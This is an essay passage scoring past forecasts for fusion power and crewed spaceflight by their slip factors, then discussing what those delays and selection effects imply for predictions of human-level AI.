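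David Rose's forecast of February 1968 was less optimistic than Bhabha's and clearer about the milestone, but its range was still much too narrow. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the original news item. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. If development took the full five years to begin, his range was 1993 to 2003. The slip factor is at least 58/30 = 1.9 from the middle of the range and 58/35 = 1.7 from its end.

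In 1980 President Carter signed a law that made it a national goal to operate a magnetic fusion demonstration plant at the turn of the century. A goal isn't quite a forecast, since a government may set an ambitious date to make people hurry. If we score this goal as a forecast anyway, its slip factor is at least 46/20 = 2.3.

### ITER and the National Ignition Facility

ITER is an international tokamak under construction in southern France. Its designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 10, but it won't generate electricity. The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and its start date has moved many times.

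Shubov gives three of these dates for when ITER would be running: by 2010 in a 1997 source, 2026 in a 2011 source, and 2035 in a 2018 source. The drift from the first to the last is (2035 − 2010) / (2018 − 1997) = 1.2, so the date was moving away faster than time was passing. But this calculation mixes two milestones. By 2017 the schedule had "first plasma", the initial test of the machine, in 2025 and full fusion in 2035. If the 1997 date was for first plasma, the drift is (2025 − 2010) / 21 = 0.7, which means that milestone was getting closer.

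The 2025 date passed too. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, report that ITER's calendar now runs to 2039. If full fusion is now scheduled for 2039, its date moved four years between 2017 and 2026, a drift of about 0.4. Measured from 1997, ITER's slip factor is already at least 29/13, or about 2.2.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is more informative because it eventually succeeded. It fires 192 lasers at a capsule of fuel, mainly for research on nuclear weapons. Its managers planned to open it in 2003, but it began operating in 2009. They aimed for ignition, a self-sustaining burn, in 2010 and then in 2012, and missed both dates. In 2013 a shot released more energy than the fuel had absorbed, which some journalists reported as a breakthrough. The yield was 14 kilojoules, less than 1% of the 1.8 megajoules of laser light used.

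By May 2016 the US Department of Energy was asking whether NIF could reach ignition at all in its existing form. A retired laboratory physicist had predicted in 1995 that it wouldn't, but he was proved wrong in December 2022, when a shot released more energy than the laser beams had delivered. The managers' dates were also badly wrong. Their 2012 target had allowed three years from the start of operations in 2009, but ignition took 13, for a final slip factor of 4.3.

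NIF was still far from being a power source. Gilinsky notes that the fusion energy was about 1% of the energy needed to power the lasers. NIF's yield had risen to 8.6 megajoules by April 2025, but Holdren calculates that this much energy would generate about one-eightieth of the electricity used in the shot.

### Company dates

Private companies have generally promised fusion much sooner than governments have. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced a reactor small enough to fit in a shipping container. It planned a test machine within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within ten, by 2024. By 2017 the project had got little further than a plasma confinement experiment, according to Fumento. The operational device has not appeared, so its slip factor is at least 12/10 = 1.2.

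Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out in 2018 to achieve fusion within ten years. Its tokamak, SPARC, can be much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. In 2022 the company planned to finish building SPARC in 2025. In September 2026 its chief scientist said that SPARC was nearly complete and would be switched on in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). The schedule slipped by about two years over those four years, a drift of roughly 0.5. The company expects its first power plant to join the grid in the early 2030s.

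The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten gave SPARC a 30% chance of "getting fusion" by 2025 and a 70% chance by 2030, with fusion defined as a Q above 5. SPARC missed the 2025 date, but the first forecast's Brier score is only 0.09 because the reviewer had thought success by then unlikely. A forecaster who had been certain of success by 2025 would have scored 1.

Helion, another American company, has a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity in 2028. In February 2026 it announced that its Polaris prototype had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees (OKDIARIO, *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*). That September, Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, described the company as quietly hedging on when it would sell electricity. A month later it was still aiming to supply 50 megawatts in 2028, according to KultureGeek's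 *Helion veut doubler la puissance de ses centrales à fusion*. The forecast hasn't failed yet, but Helion would have to go from an experiment to a working plant in about two years, and nobody has reached electrical breakeven.

ITER's chief scientist, Alain Becoulet, says that nobody will connect a fusion plant to the grid within the next five to ten years. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă* repeats his remark from the *Financial Times*. His forecast and those of Helion and Commonwealth can't all be right, so the two companies will provide an unusually clear test.

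| Stated in | Forecast or goal | Due | Slip factor by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1955 | Bhabha: a controlled method | 1975 | 3.35 if NIF counts, otherwise at least 3.55 |
| 1968 | Rose: power on the grid | 1993–2003 | at least 58/30 = 1.9 |
| 1980 | US law: demonstration plant | about 2000 | at least 46/20 = 2.3 |
| 1997 | ITER running | 2010 | at least 29/13 = 2.2 |
| 2009 (opening) | NIF: ignition | 2012 | 13/3 = 4.3 (final) |
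| 2014 | Lockheed Martin: operational device | 2024 | at least 12/10 = 1.2 |

### Has fusion always been 30 years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the old joke that fusion is always decades away by collecting predictions from 45 publications. They recorded the year of each prediction and how many years away it put fusion, using the midpoint when a writer gave a range. They treated predictions of the first plant to supply the grid separately from predictions of the first commercial plant.

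They first fitted a straight line to each group. The expected wait for a demonstration plant fell by 0.25 years per calendar year, and the wait for a commercial plant fell by 0.43. (One sentence in their article swaps these figures, but their table lists them correctly.) Since drift is 1 plus the yearly change in the wait, the drifts are 0.75 and 0.57. If these drifts stayed constant, the slip factors would be about 4 and 2.3.

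Neither line is reliable. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so if the true drift were 1, as in the joke, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in five or six. The year of publication explains less than 8% of the variation in either group. If extended, the lines reach a wait of zero in about 2105 for the demonstration plant and 2100 for the commercial one, so the commercial plant would come first.

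Curves fit the predictions better, and the curve for a demonstration plant shows the predicted wait rising until 2006 and then falling. The last two columns below convert the original figures into dates and drift.

| Year of remark | Fitted wait in years | Implied date | Drift over the previous decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
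| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking" and that progress is accelerating. Their curve supports this for the last decade, when the expected date stayed near 2040. Over the full thirty years, though, the expected date moved back by more than 28 years and the wait shrank by only a year and a half, a drift of 0.95. The joke was therefore close to true for most of the period.

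Even this result depends heavily on one remark. Of the 23 remarks about a demonstration plant, only one is from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 report and reads "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", in the past tense, so it may describe an earlier hope. Without it, the straight line for demonstration plants has a drift of 0.43 instead of 0.75, its p-value falls from 0.21 to about 0.016, and it reaches zero in about 2056 instead of 2105. The remaining remarks are therefore fair evidence that expected dates have come closer since 2000. However, half of them are from 2020 to 2022, when private companies, which need to attract investors, were announcing early dates.

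In the commercial group, eleven of the 26 entries are versions of the joke itself. The researchers kept them on the grounds that a writer who repeats "always 50 years away" probably shares the feeling. That is hard to accept for a 2011 book that they counted as a 50-year forecast even though it set out to dispel the idea. Without the eleven jokes, the drift falls from 0.57 to about 0.40, but the 15 remaining remarks are too few and too scattered to establish a trend (p ≈ 0.23). The number in the joke was usually 50 years between 1996 and 2011, and 30 from 2018 onwards.

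Rafelski and Steinmetz published a similar chart in 2026, using forecasts that others had compiled from 1986 to 2025. It plots the predicted date against the year of the prediction, so the slope of a fitted line is the drift. When fusion arrives, the line should meet the diagonal on which the predicted date equals the year of the prediction. They take the chart to mean that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future.

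Takeda and colleagues drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of evidence, and perhaps from some of the same remarks. The chart can't settle the disagreement because it records what people expected, not how well reactors worked. Rafelski and Steinmetz distrust the crowd's dates for one type of reactor, but they prefer other routes to fusion and are optimistic about when one will succeed. They would be surprised if a reactor unrelated to ITER weren't operating before 2039.

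### Would more money have made the dates right?

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on funding. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion was "funded at a sub-critical level" for much of the time. Budgets rose after the 1970s oil crisis and collapsed when oil became cheap again.

The best evidence for this defence is a US plan from 1976 that gave different timetables for different budgets. Shubov converts the amounts into 2020 dollars:

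| Level of effort | Cost per year | Years needed | Implied date | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | $9 billion | 11 | 1987 | $99 billion |
| Medium | $4.5 billion | 14 | 1990 | $63 billion |
| Low | $3 billion | 26 | 2002 | $78 billion |
| Too low to succeed | $1.2 billion | never | none | |

Between 1978 and 2015 the United States spent an average of $460 million a year on magnetic fusion, less than two-fifths of the level at which the planners expected no result. The dates of 1987, 1990 and 2002 were conditional on funding that the program never received, so they cannot be scored as right or wrong. The planners' forecast of no result on a low budget has been correct so far, but it would also have been correct if fusion were much harder than they thought.

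A government deciding whether to rely on fusion would still have needed a date that did not depend on the budget. An official in 1976 who trusted the plan completely and thought the four budgets equally likely should have given fusion a 25% chance of arriving by 1987, 50% by 1990 and 75% by 2002, with a 25% chance of never arriving. Quoting only the 1990 date would have hidden the chance that fusion would never arrive.

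Past budgets were a reason to give the lowest level more weight than that. From 1960 to 1974 the United States had spent only about $200 million a year. But spending had just jumped to about $1 billion, so it wasn't foolish to hope for a further rise. Fusion forecasts in 1976 also depended on the price of oil and on Congress's willingness to keep funding the research, so forecasters should have given a much wider range than the engineering alone required.

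A lack of funding doesn't excuse every missed date. Rose's 1968 forecast, as printed, had no budget condition. The politicians who set the goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000 also controlled the money for it. NIF cost at least $4 billion instead of the planned $1 billion and still reached ignition ten years after its revised target. ITER's expected cost rose from $6 billion to about $22 billion, according to Gilinsky, while its schedule slipped. NIF and ITER both had large budgets, though ITER also had to share decisions among dozens of countries, and an earlier, larger design for it had proved too expensive.

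Measured plasma performance gives some support to both sides. Shubov tracks the best plasma pressure multiplied by confinement time, which is another form of the triple product because pressure depends on density and temperature. The record rose from 0.000003 bar-seconds in 1960 to 4 in 1997, an increase of about 1.3 million times, or one doubling every 1.8 years. A deuterium-tritium reactor needs about 16 bar-seconds, two doublings above the 1997 record, which the trend would have reached in about 2001.

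Instead, progress stalled. The records of the 1990s still stood in 2021, and no magnetic machine has beaten the Q of 0.63 that JET reached in 1997. Researchers had improved their plasmas partly by building larger tokamaks. The plasma ring's radius was 0.67 metres in a 1958 Soviet machine and almost 3 metres in JET. ITER's will be 6.2 metres, and no single country was willing to pay for a machine of that size. A forecaster who extended the curve in 1997 would have got the date wrong, even though the curve had held for 37 years, because the next step required a machine that nobody had agreed to fund.

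Lack of money and difficult physics are therefore partly the same explanation. If the 1946 patent had been right about confinement, a reactor with a radius of 1.3 metres would have been enough, and nobody would have needed $3 billion a year. Fusion became too expensive because plasmas lost heat much faster than the first designers expected.

Money for a better plasma also wouldn't have solved the remaining engineering problems. Holdren explains in his notes for the Belfer Center that the neutrons weaken a reactor's structure and make its metals radioactive. NIF manages about two shots a day, while a laser power plant would need around 864,000, or ten a second. NIF's fuel pellets cost about $10,000 each when Holdren last checked, and a power plant would need them for a few cents. Tritium is another obstacle because it hardly exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a one-gigawatt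 plant would burn 160 kilograms a year, whereas the laboratories that store it typically hold 10 to 100 grams. The plant would have to make its own tritium from lithium and also capture the neutrons' energy, which they consider a harder problem than scaling up today's experiments.

Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, though he admits that he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017. In 1989 he led a committee that put large-scale commercial fusion at 2015 at the earliest, and probably at 2030 or later. Even this leading sceptic's date has therefore moved from "probably not before 2030" to "not before 2050" in 35 years, a drift of about 0.6. But the 1989 estimate was a limit on how early fusion could come, and nothing since then has contradicted it.

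## Scoring the spaceflight predictions

It is hard to say how much of fusion's delay came from a lack of money and how much from difficult physics, but the two are easier to separate for spaceflight. Some scientists once denied that spaceflight was possible, but by the 1950s engineers could calculate a route to Mars and the fuel it would take, so the delays since then need an explanation other than difficult physics.

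### Studies, targets and forecasts

Lists of failed Mars predictions mix up technical studies, official targets and personal forecasts. A technical study describes a flight that engineers could carry out if somebody paid for it. It can't be late, because it doesn't predict when anyone will fly. An official target is a date that a government or company has adopted, and it's worth scoring for lateness because people plan around it. A personal forecast is what somebody expects to happen.

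Wernher von Braun, who led the development of NASA's Saturn V Moon rocket, made statements of each kind. In 1952 he published a study of a Mars expedition with a crew of 70 in ten 4,000-ton ships. According to *Humans to Mars*, a NASA history of such plans (Portree, 2001), ferry rockets would have needed 950 flights to lift the parts into orbit, burning about 5.3 million tons of propellant at a cost of $500 million. Von Braun gave no date for the expedition. His study began as the appendix to a novel. Portree thinks he wrote the novel to relieve boredom, while Jackson (2022), in *The Mars Project*, says he hoped to stir up enthusiasm for spaceflight.

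His personal forecast was far more cautious. In 1954 he wrote that he was sure people would go to Mars, but that it would be "a century or more" before they were ready. That forecast isn't due until at least 2054.

By Portree's count, engineers produced more than 1,000 studies of crewed Mars flights between 1950 and 2000. These studies should not be scored as failed predictions, and proposals in shorter lists of dates can be mistaken for predictions too. TIME's *Why Humanity Keeps Putting Off the Trip to Mars* lists 1982, 1986, 2000, 2010, 2019 and 2030. Von Braun proposed 1982, a committee proposed 1986 if Congress provided the money, and Vice President Spiro Agnew favoured 2000. Space experts suggested 2010 for a joint flight with the Soviet Union. An American president adopted 2019, the only one of these dates to get a president's backing, and journalists gave 2030.

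### The proposal for 1982

Von Braun presented his plan for a 1982 Mars landing to the Space Task Group on 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing. President Nixon had asked the group, led by Vice President Agnew, for advice on NASA's future. According to NASA's catalogue entry for the briefing, *Manned Mars Landing*, Agnew had given the agency 30 days to prepare a plan. Von Braun later described the result as a "very consistent and good and plausible story".

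A Mars plan called for twelve astronauts in two nuclear-powered ships to leave Earth orbit on 12 November 1981, reach Mars on 9 August 1982 and return on 14 August 1983. The dates are exact because they were based on the planets' orbits. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only once every 26 months, so a planner can name the day without being sure of the year. A ship that is a few months late must wait more than two years for the next chance.

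Between 1954 and 1969, von Braun's date for Mars moved at least 72 years earlier, a drift of (1982 − 2054) / 15 = −4.8. The Moon landing was a good reason to expect Mars sooner, but in 1969 he was also asking for money, whereas in 1954 he had said what he expected. He told the committee that NASA's budget would have to peak at $7 billion a year in 1975. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, put the peak at $9 billion later in the decade. The budget at the time was about $4 billion and falling.

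In the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), the committee offered Nixon a choice of dates:

| Option | Budget needed | First crewed flight to Mars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest possible | more than the committee thought NASA could get | 1981 |
| Option I | $8–10 billion a year by 1980 | mid-1980s |
| Option II | $5.7 billion in 1976 and nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
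| Option III | $5.7 billion in 1976 | left open |

The committee recommended a Mars landing "before the end of this century" and judged that NASA could manage one within 15 years. At the launch of Apollo 11, Agnew had already offered the opinion, which he called his "individual feeling", that the country should aim for Mars by 2000.

Nixon didn't adopt any of these dates. He asked Congress for $3.38 billion for NASA's next budget, rather than the $4.5 billion Paine had wanted. NASA closed the Saturn V production line, and in March 1970 Nixon said only that "we will eventually send men to explore the planet Mars". Von Braun's date depended on a condition that failed within months, so the date is void, like those in the 1976 fusion plan. Scoring it anyway gives a slip factor of at least 57/13 = 4.4. The committee's recommended date of 2000 has a slip factor of at least 57/31 = 1.8.

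An unconditional forecast in August 1969 should still have given 1982 a low probability. Six days before the briefing, the chairman of the Senate space committee had said it was not the time to commit to Mars. In a Gallup poll, 53% of Americans opposed a Mars mission and 39% favoured one. The day after the briefing, the Mariner 7 probe flew past Mars. Its pictures and those of its twin showed a cratered landscape that made life there seem less likely, which removed much of the reason for going.

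### The deadline of 2019

President George H.W. Bush made another proposal on 20 July 1989. In a speech published by his presidential library, he called for a space station, then a return to the Moon, then a trip to Mars. He said it would not be "a 10-year plan like Apollo" and gave no date for a Mars landing. NASA spent 90 days studying how to do it, and its proposed dates for the first Mars landing included 2011 and 2016.

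NASA also estimated that a Moon base and a first Mars expedition would cost $258 billion, including a reserve of $141 billion for surprises and changes of plan. Running both outposts until 2025 would bring the total to $541 billion. Richard Truly, then the head of NASA, ordered his staff to remove the cost section and shred most of the copies. The figures leaked anyway, and critics quoted the highest ones without mentioning how much was reserve. Meanwhile, engineers at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory claimed they could reach Mars within a decade for $40 billion. A National Research Council committee judged their plan relatively risky and thought they had underestimated the engineering.

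In May 1990 Bush set a deadline of 20 July 2019 for planting the American flag on Mars. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that he didn't say how he would pay for it. He had asked Congress for $216 million to start, and by the end of June the House of Representatives had cut all of it. Congress raised NASA's total budget by $1.8 billion but included nothing for Mars.

The slip factor by 2026 is at least 36/29 = 1.2, a mild figure that doesn't reflect how early the target failed. Anyone who followed the budget could have written off the 2019 target by the end of 1990, nearly three decades before the date passed.

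### Musk's dates

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 with Mars as its goal. In *Musk on Mars*, the blogger mceglowski has compiled Musk's predicted dates for Mars missions from interviews, talks and posts. The table below adds one from July 2026, which Jin (2026) reported in *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*. Some dates are for leaving Earth and others are for landing, which comes about six months later.

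| Said in | People to Mars | A ship without a crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 2021 at best, 2026–2031 at worst | |
| October 2012 | 2024–2027 | |
| April and June 2016 | 2024–2025 | 2018 |
| September 2017 | 2024 | 2022 |
| December 2020 | 2026, or 2024 with luck | 2022 |
| December 2021 | 2026 at best, 2031 at worst | |
| September 2024 | 2028 | 2026 |
| March 2025 | probably 2031, perhaps 2029 | end of 2026 |
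| July 2026 | 2031–2033 | |

Musk's central date for a crewed Mars flight barely moved between October 2012 and December 2020, going from 2025.5 to 2026, a drift of 0.06 years per year. By July 2026 it had moved to 2032, a drift of 6 / 5.6 = 1.1 years per year. Mceglowski sees a Mars landing that always recedes over the horizon as the obvious pattern, but Musk's predictions for crewed flights fit it only in recent years.

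His predictions for uncrewed flights fit the complaint much better. The predicted date moved from 2018 in his April 2016 statement to 2026 in his March 2025 statement, a drift of about 0.9. In 2016, 2020 and 2024, he put the first ship about two years away. The 2018 date was for Red Dragon, a modified version of the capsule that SpaceX was already building, and the company dropped it in 2017 in favour of a much larger rocket. The 2018 prediction has a slip factor of at least 10/2 = 5.

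Some of these statements were forecasts and some were targets. In 2012 Musk said "That's my estimate", but in 2016 he called 2024 "the game plan". In December 2020 he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would send people in 2026. If that meant 90%, his Brier score will be 0.81 at the end of 2026, because SpaceX has no ship ready to take them.

Starship, the rocket Musk is counting on, first reached orbit in September 2026 (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). SpaceX had not yet moved propellant from one Starship to another in orbit, which a ship bound for Mars would need. In February 2026 Musk said that the company now prioritized a city on the Moon over Mars, because it could launch to the Moon every ten days but to Mars only every 26 months. He still expected to begin building on Mars in five to seven years. In May SpaceX announced a crewed flight past Mars without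 landing, but gave no date (Wicho, 2026, *SpaceX anuncia la primera (e inverosímil) misión tripulada de un Starship*).

### Shuttle, station and Moon programs

Funded projects may be a fairer test than Mars, since no government ever paid for a trip there. In 1969 NASA planned to fly a reusable Space Shuttle in 1975. It flew in 1981, for a final slip factor of 12/6 = 2.0. The plan also called for 90 Shuttle flights a year by 1980, with 42 serving a space station and 48 a Moon base. NASA flew 135 missions in thirty years, an average of 4.5 a year, and never more than nine in one year.

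Part of that gap exists because the prediction assumed a Moon base to supply, and there was none. The cost estimate was also wrong. In 1970 Nixon's science advisers quoted an estimate of $5 million per flight, or 1% of the cost of a Saturn V. NASA later gave the average as about $450 million, which is more than ten times the estimate even after adjusting for inflation. The estimate was for a fully reusable system, but the Shuttle that NASA could afford to build threw away its main fuel tank. A space program also has to pay its engineers and launch crews however often it flies, so the low flight rate made each flight more expensive.

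Space Station Freedom had a similar history. In July 1989 it was a $30-billion program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Urges Moon Base, Trip to Mars*, and NASA planned to finish it in 1999 or 2000. A year later, a NASA panel calculated that astronauts would have to spend 6,200 hours on maintenance spacewalks before a permanent crew could move in, and 3,700 hours a year after that. Each part might work, but until then nobody had added up the repairs all the parts would need. NASA simplified the station, and after 1993 redesigned it with Russian hardware as the International Space Station.

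Astronauts finished the main assembly in 2011, which gives a slip factor of 22/10.5 = 2.1. Bush's own goal was looser. In a June 1990 speech published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he said he wanted Freedom "up before the century is out". The first long-term crew moved into its successor in November 2000, two months before the century ended, so a generous judge could count his goal as met.

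In 2004, President George W. Bush announced a plan to return astronauts to the Moon around 2015. The resulting program, Constellation, never flew a crew. The Obama administration cancelled it in 2010 after a review found that its budget didn't match its goals, though NASA kept its Orion capsule. The landing was forecast to take 11 years and hasn't happened after 22, so its slip factor is at least 22/11 = 2.0.

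Orion is now part of Artemis, the current Moon program. In March 2019 NASA was planning a landing in 2028 when Vice President Mike Pence told it to land by 2024 instead. The target has since moved to 2025, 2026, 2027 and now back to 2028. Measured from Pence's announcement, the drift is 4/7, or about 0.6, and the slip factor is at least 7/5 = 1.4, but the date hasn't slipped at all from the earlier plan. Pence's order may have made NASA hurry, but its 2024 target was a poor forecast of the landing date.

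Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. Artemis III was planned as the Moon landing, but in February NASA changed it to a rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. On 23 October NASA confirmed the rehearsal for 2027 and the landing for 2028. A prediction of "Artemis III by 2027" could therefore come true without a Moon landing.

Even the rehearsal, as described in CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, requires three of the world's most powerful rockets to launch in quick succession. Orion must then dock with test versions of two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin. NASA will choose between the companies as late as it can. China plans to land its own astronauts on the Moon by 2030. SpaceX hopes to land a Starship there at the end of 2027, but this is a planning date and the refuelling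 test comes first, according to *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026). In September NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told employees that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario", according to Sauers's *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (2026).

### Why Apollo met its date

In May 1961, when American astronauts had spent a total of about 15 minutes in space, President Kennedy asked for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, 8.2 years after his request. The deadline allowed 8.6 years, so the slip factor is 0.95.

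Apollo had far more money than its successors. NASA's spending peaked at almost $6 billion a year, and its workforce, including contractors, at 420,000. In 1966 the agency took about 4.4% of the federal budget, compared with less than half a percent in recent years. Apollo had a fixed date and Congress provided the money needed to meet it, whereas later presidents decided roughly what NASA could spend and let the dates slip.

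The program also had one goal that everyone could recognize. Senator J. W. Fulbright said in 1969 that the most important reason for going to the Moon was to beat the Russians. Having a single goal made it easier to settle arguments about what to do next. When the lunar lander wasn't ready for a test in Earth orbit in 1968, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without it. The crew flew that December, so the program made progress while the lander was delayed.

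Finally, Apollo didn't require a scientific discovery. Engineers had to build a much bigger rocket and learn to dock in orbit, and they could test both one step at a time. Success still wasn't certain. A fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, and the first landing came only five months before the deadline, which left time for one more attempt that year. A second serious accident might have made Apollo miss its deadline.

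NASA's planners drew the wrong lesson from this success. In September 1969 they pointed out that American spacecraft had grown from 31 pounds to 50 tons since 1958, a factor of about 3,200, or roughly one doubling a year. If that trend continued, a Mars ship in the 1980s would be a modest step. But the trend depended on funding, which was already shrinking. In the three years before the Space Task Group's report, NASA's annual spending had fallen by about a third and its workforce from 420,000 to 190,000. The group still cited "the Apollo success" as evidence that a Mars landing within 15 years was feasible. Apollo had shown NASA's skill, but it was weak evidence of what Congress would fund.

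Von Braun said that summer that Apollo had spoiled people at NASA, who were waiting "for another man on a white horse" to offer them a planet as Kennedy had offered the Moon. Truly and his colleagues made the same mistake in 1989, when they assumed that a large budget would follow Bush's speech. Kennedy's speech had worked because Congress was frightened of the Soviet Union, but Bush spoke as the Cold War was ending and the federal debt was reaching $3 trillion.

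Isaacman is now using Apollo as a model for Artemis. He points out that NASA went from the return of Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 in nine months, Daily Sabah's *Back to moon* reports. But those months came after more than seven years of heavy spending, when the rockets existed and the lander was almost ready. Artemis has a working capsule and rocket, but neither of its landers has carried anyone.

### What carries over to human-level AI

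The National Research Council committee that reviewed Bush's plans in 1990 wrote that the pace of such a program is "inherently determined by social and political decision-making processes". The Mars dates of 1982 and 2019 and the end of Constellation fit that well. Starship is a weaker fit because SpaceX doesn't need a vote in Congress to aim for Mars, and it has had a determined owner and a lot of money, but its dates slipped too. Those delays have come mostly from the difficulty of getting many new parts to work together, along with Musk's habit of replacing a modest plan with a bigger one.

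Gaps in scientific knowledge played a small part. The landing gliders von Braun proposed in 1952 needed a much thicker atmosphere than Mars has, and doctors still had to learn how people cope with years in space. But planners could list such problems and work on them one at a time.

Spaceflight differs from human-level AI mainly because a Mars planner knows the distance, the mass of the ship and roughly how many launches it takes, while AI researchers have no agreed list of what is missing. McCarthy gave that as his reason for a range of five to 500 years. Like spaceflight companies, AI companies need very expensive equipment and announce their own dates while raising money.

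The delays of 1970 and 1990 are therefore poor evidence about an AI project that already has funding, although they are a warning about one that still needs it. The Shuttle and the space station are better comparisons, because NASA had the money and knew the physics, yet each took about twice as long as planned. An AI company might be late for the same reasons even if it knew exactly what to build, and it would need more time if it had to find that out first.

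## Correcting the record for the predictions it leaves out

Human-level AI, fusion power and crewed flights to Mars have not arrived yet, so the only predictions of their arrival that can be shown to have failed are those whose dates have passed. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would come in 2150 may be wrong by a century, but nobody can show that yet. A list of failed predictions can therefore give a false picture of what forecasters believed, even if every entry is accurate.

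### Why failed predictions look hasty

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses imaginary forecasters to illustrate the problem. Suppose three people predict when an event will happen in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, one says it is 10 years away, one says 20 and one says 30. By the end of 2010 it hasn't happened.

| Predicted in | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
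| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

The nine predictions average 20 years. The six failures average less:

(3 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 6 = 16.7 years

The three open predictions average 26.7 years. Forecasters' habits never changed, but someone comparing the failed predictions with the open ones would conclude that forecasters had learned to allow ten more years.

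The distortion is large only when the predicted waits are about as long as the gaps between predictions. If the three rounds had taken place in 1780, 1880 and 1980, all nine predictions would have failed by the end of 2010, so the average for the failures would be the same as the average for the whole set. In the AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used, both the waits and the gaps are around twenty years.

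Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failed predictions among their 95, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. They plotted how far ahead each predicted date was and saw an "uncanny similarity" between these and the other predictions. They inferred that recent predictions probably had the same biases and errors as the old ones.

The imaginary forecasters show why this doesn't follow. If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter timelines than the whole set, so a close match suggests that habits changed. Suppose a new round of forecasters makes predictions at the end of 2010. The failures are split 3:2:1 between 10, 20 and 30 years, while the nine older predictions are split 3:3:3. For the whole set to match the failures' split, the new round needs at least nine people, of whom six say 10 years, three say 20 and nobody says 30.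 Their predictions would average 13.3 years, compared with 20 for the forecasters of 1980.

In this example, the predictions changed towards shorter waits, which is an improvement only if the event really has come closer. AI Impacts is therefore too generous when it remarks that a change of habits would seem to be good news about current predictions if the old ones were bad.

Fifteen predictions are also too few to establish a match. In the example, individual predictions vary by about 8 years around their average, so the average of 15 would typically be off by about two years by chance. Real predictions vary much more, and a similarity between two graphs can't rule out a difference of three years. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that current predictions are wrong, because a prediction of "twenty years" was wrong in 1960 but could still be right if made in 2010.

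### Comparing early and late predictions

A better method is to sort predictions by when people made them, whether or not they have failed. The six statements from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the predictions from before and after 2000 have very similar distributions. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differs between these two groups by at most about 15 percentage points. According to AI Impacts' unpublished calculations, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. This fits the weak correlation, 0.13, between the date of a prediction and how many years ahead it placed AI.

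The median timeline in Michie's survey was the third longest of the eleven that AI Impacts compared, so the optimism from before 1980 may have been mainly among people who made public statements.

People who keep predicting similar waits as the decades pass might be ignoring what happens around them. AI Impacts counts this as some evidence against their accuracy, but points out that a reasonable forecaster could do the same. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however many years have already passed without it, will always predict a 50% chance of it arriving within about 20 years.

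### Who publishes a date

People who expect human-level AI within twenty years have a good reason to work on it and write about it. Someone who thinks it is a century away will probably work on something else, and editors have little use for an article arguing that it is far off. This could help explain why, in the figures Grace published, researchers who specialized in general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

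Doubters who do speak up often give no date. A chart of predicted dates can't include Shannon's "a long way in the future" or the opinion that AI is impossible. Armstrong and Sotala mention several people who held that opinion, including the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 from a theorem in logic that no machine could match the human mind. His argument was as much a prediction about AI as Simon's forecast was.

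A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 researchers expect a machine in 20 years and another 100 expect it in 60, so the average is 40. Half of the first group publish their dates, but only a tenth of the second group do. The published average is then:

(50 × 20 + 10 × 60) / 60 = 26.7 years

After another thirty years without the machine, all fifty of the published 20-year predictions have failed and the ten 60-year predictions are still open. A historian who collects only the failures will report an average of 20 years, half the researchers' actual average. The shares in this example are invented, and the closest thing to a measurement is the gap of roughly a decade between surveys and public statements about AI, which is itself uncertain.

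### Experts who said it couldn't be done

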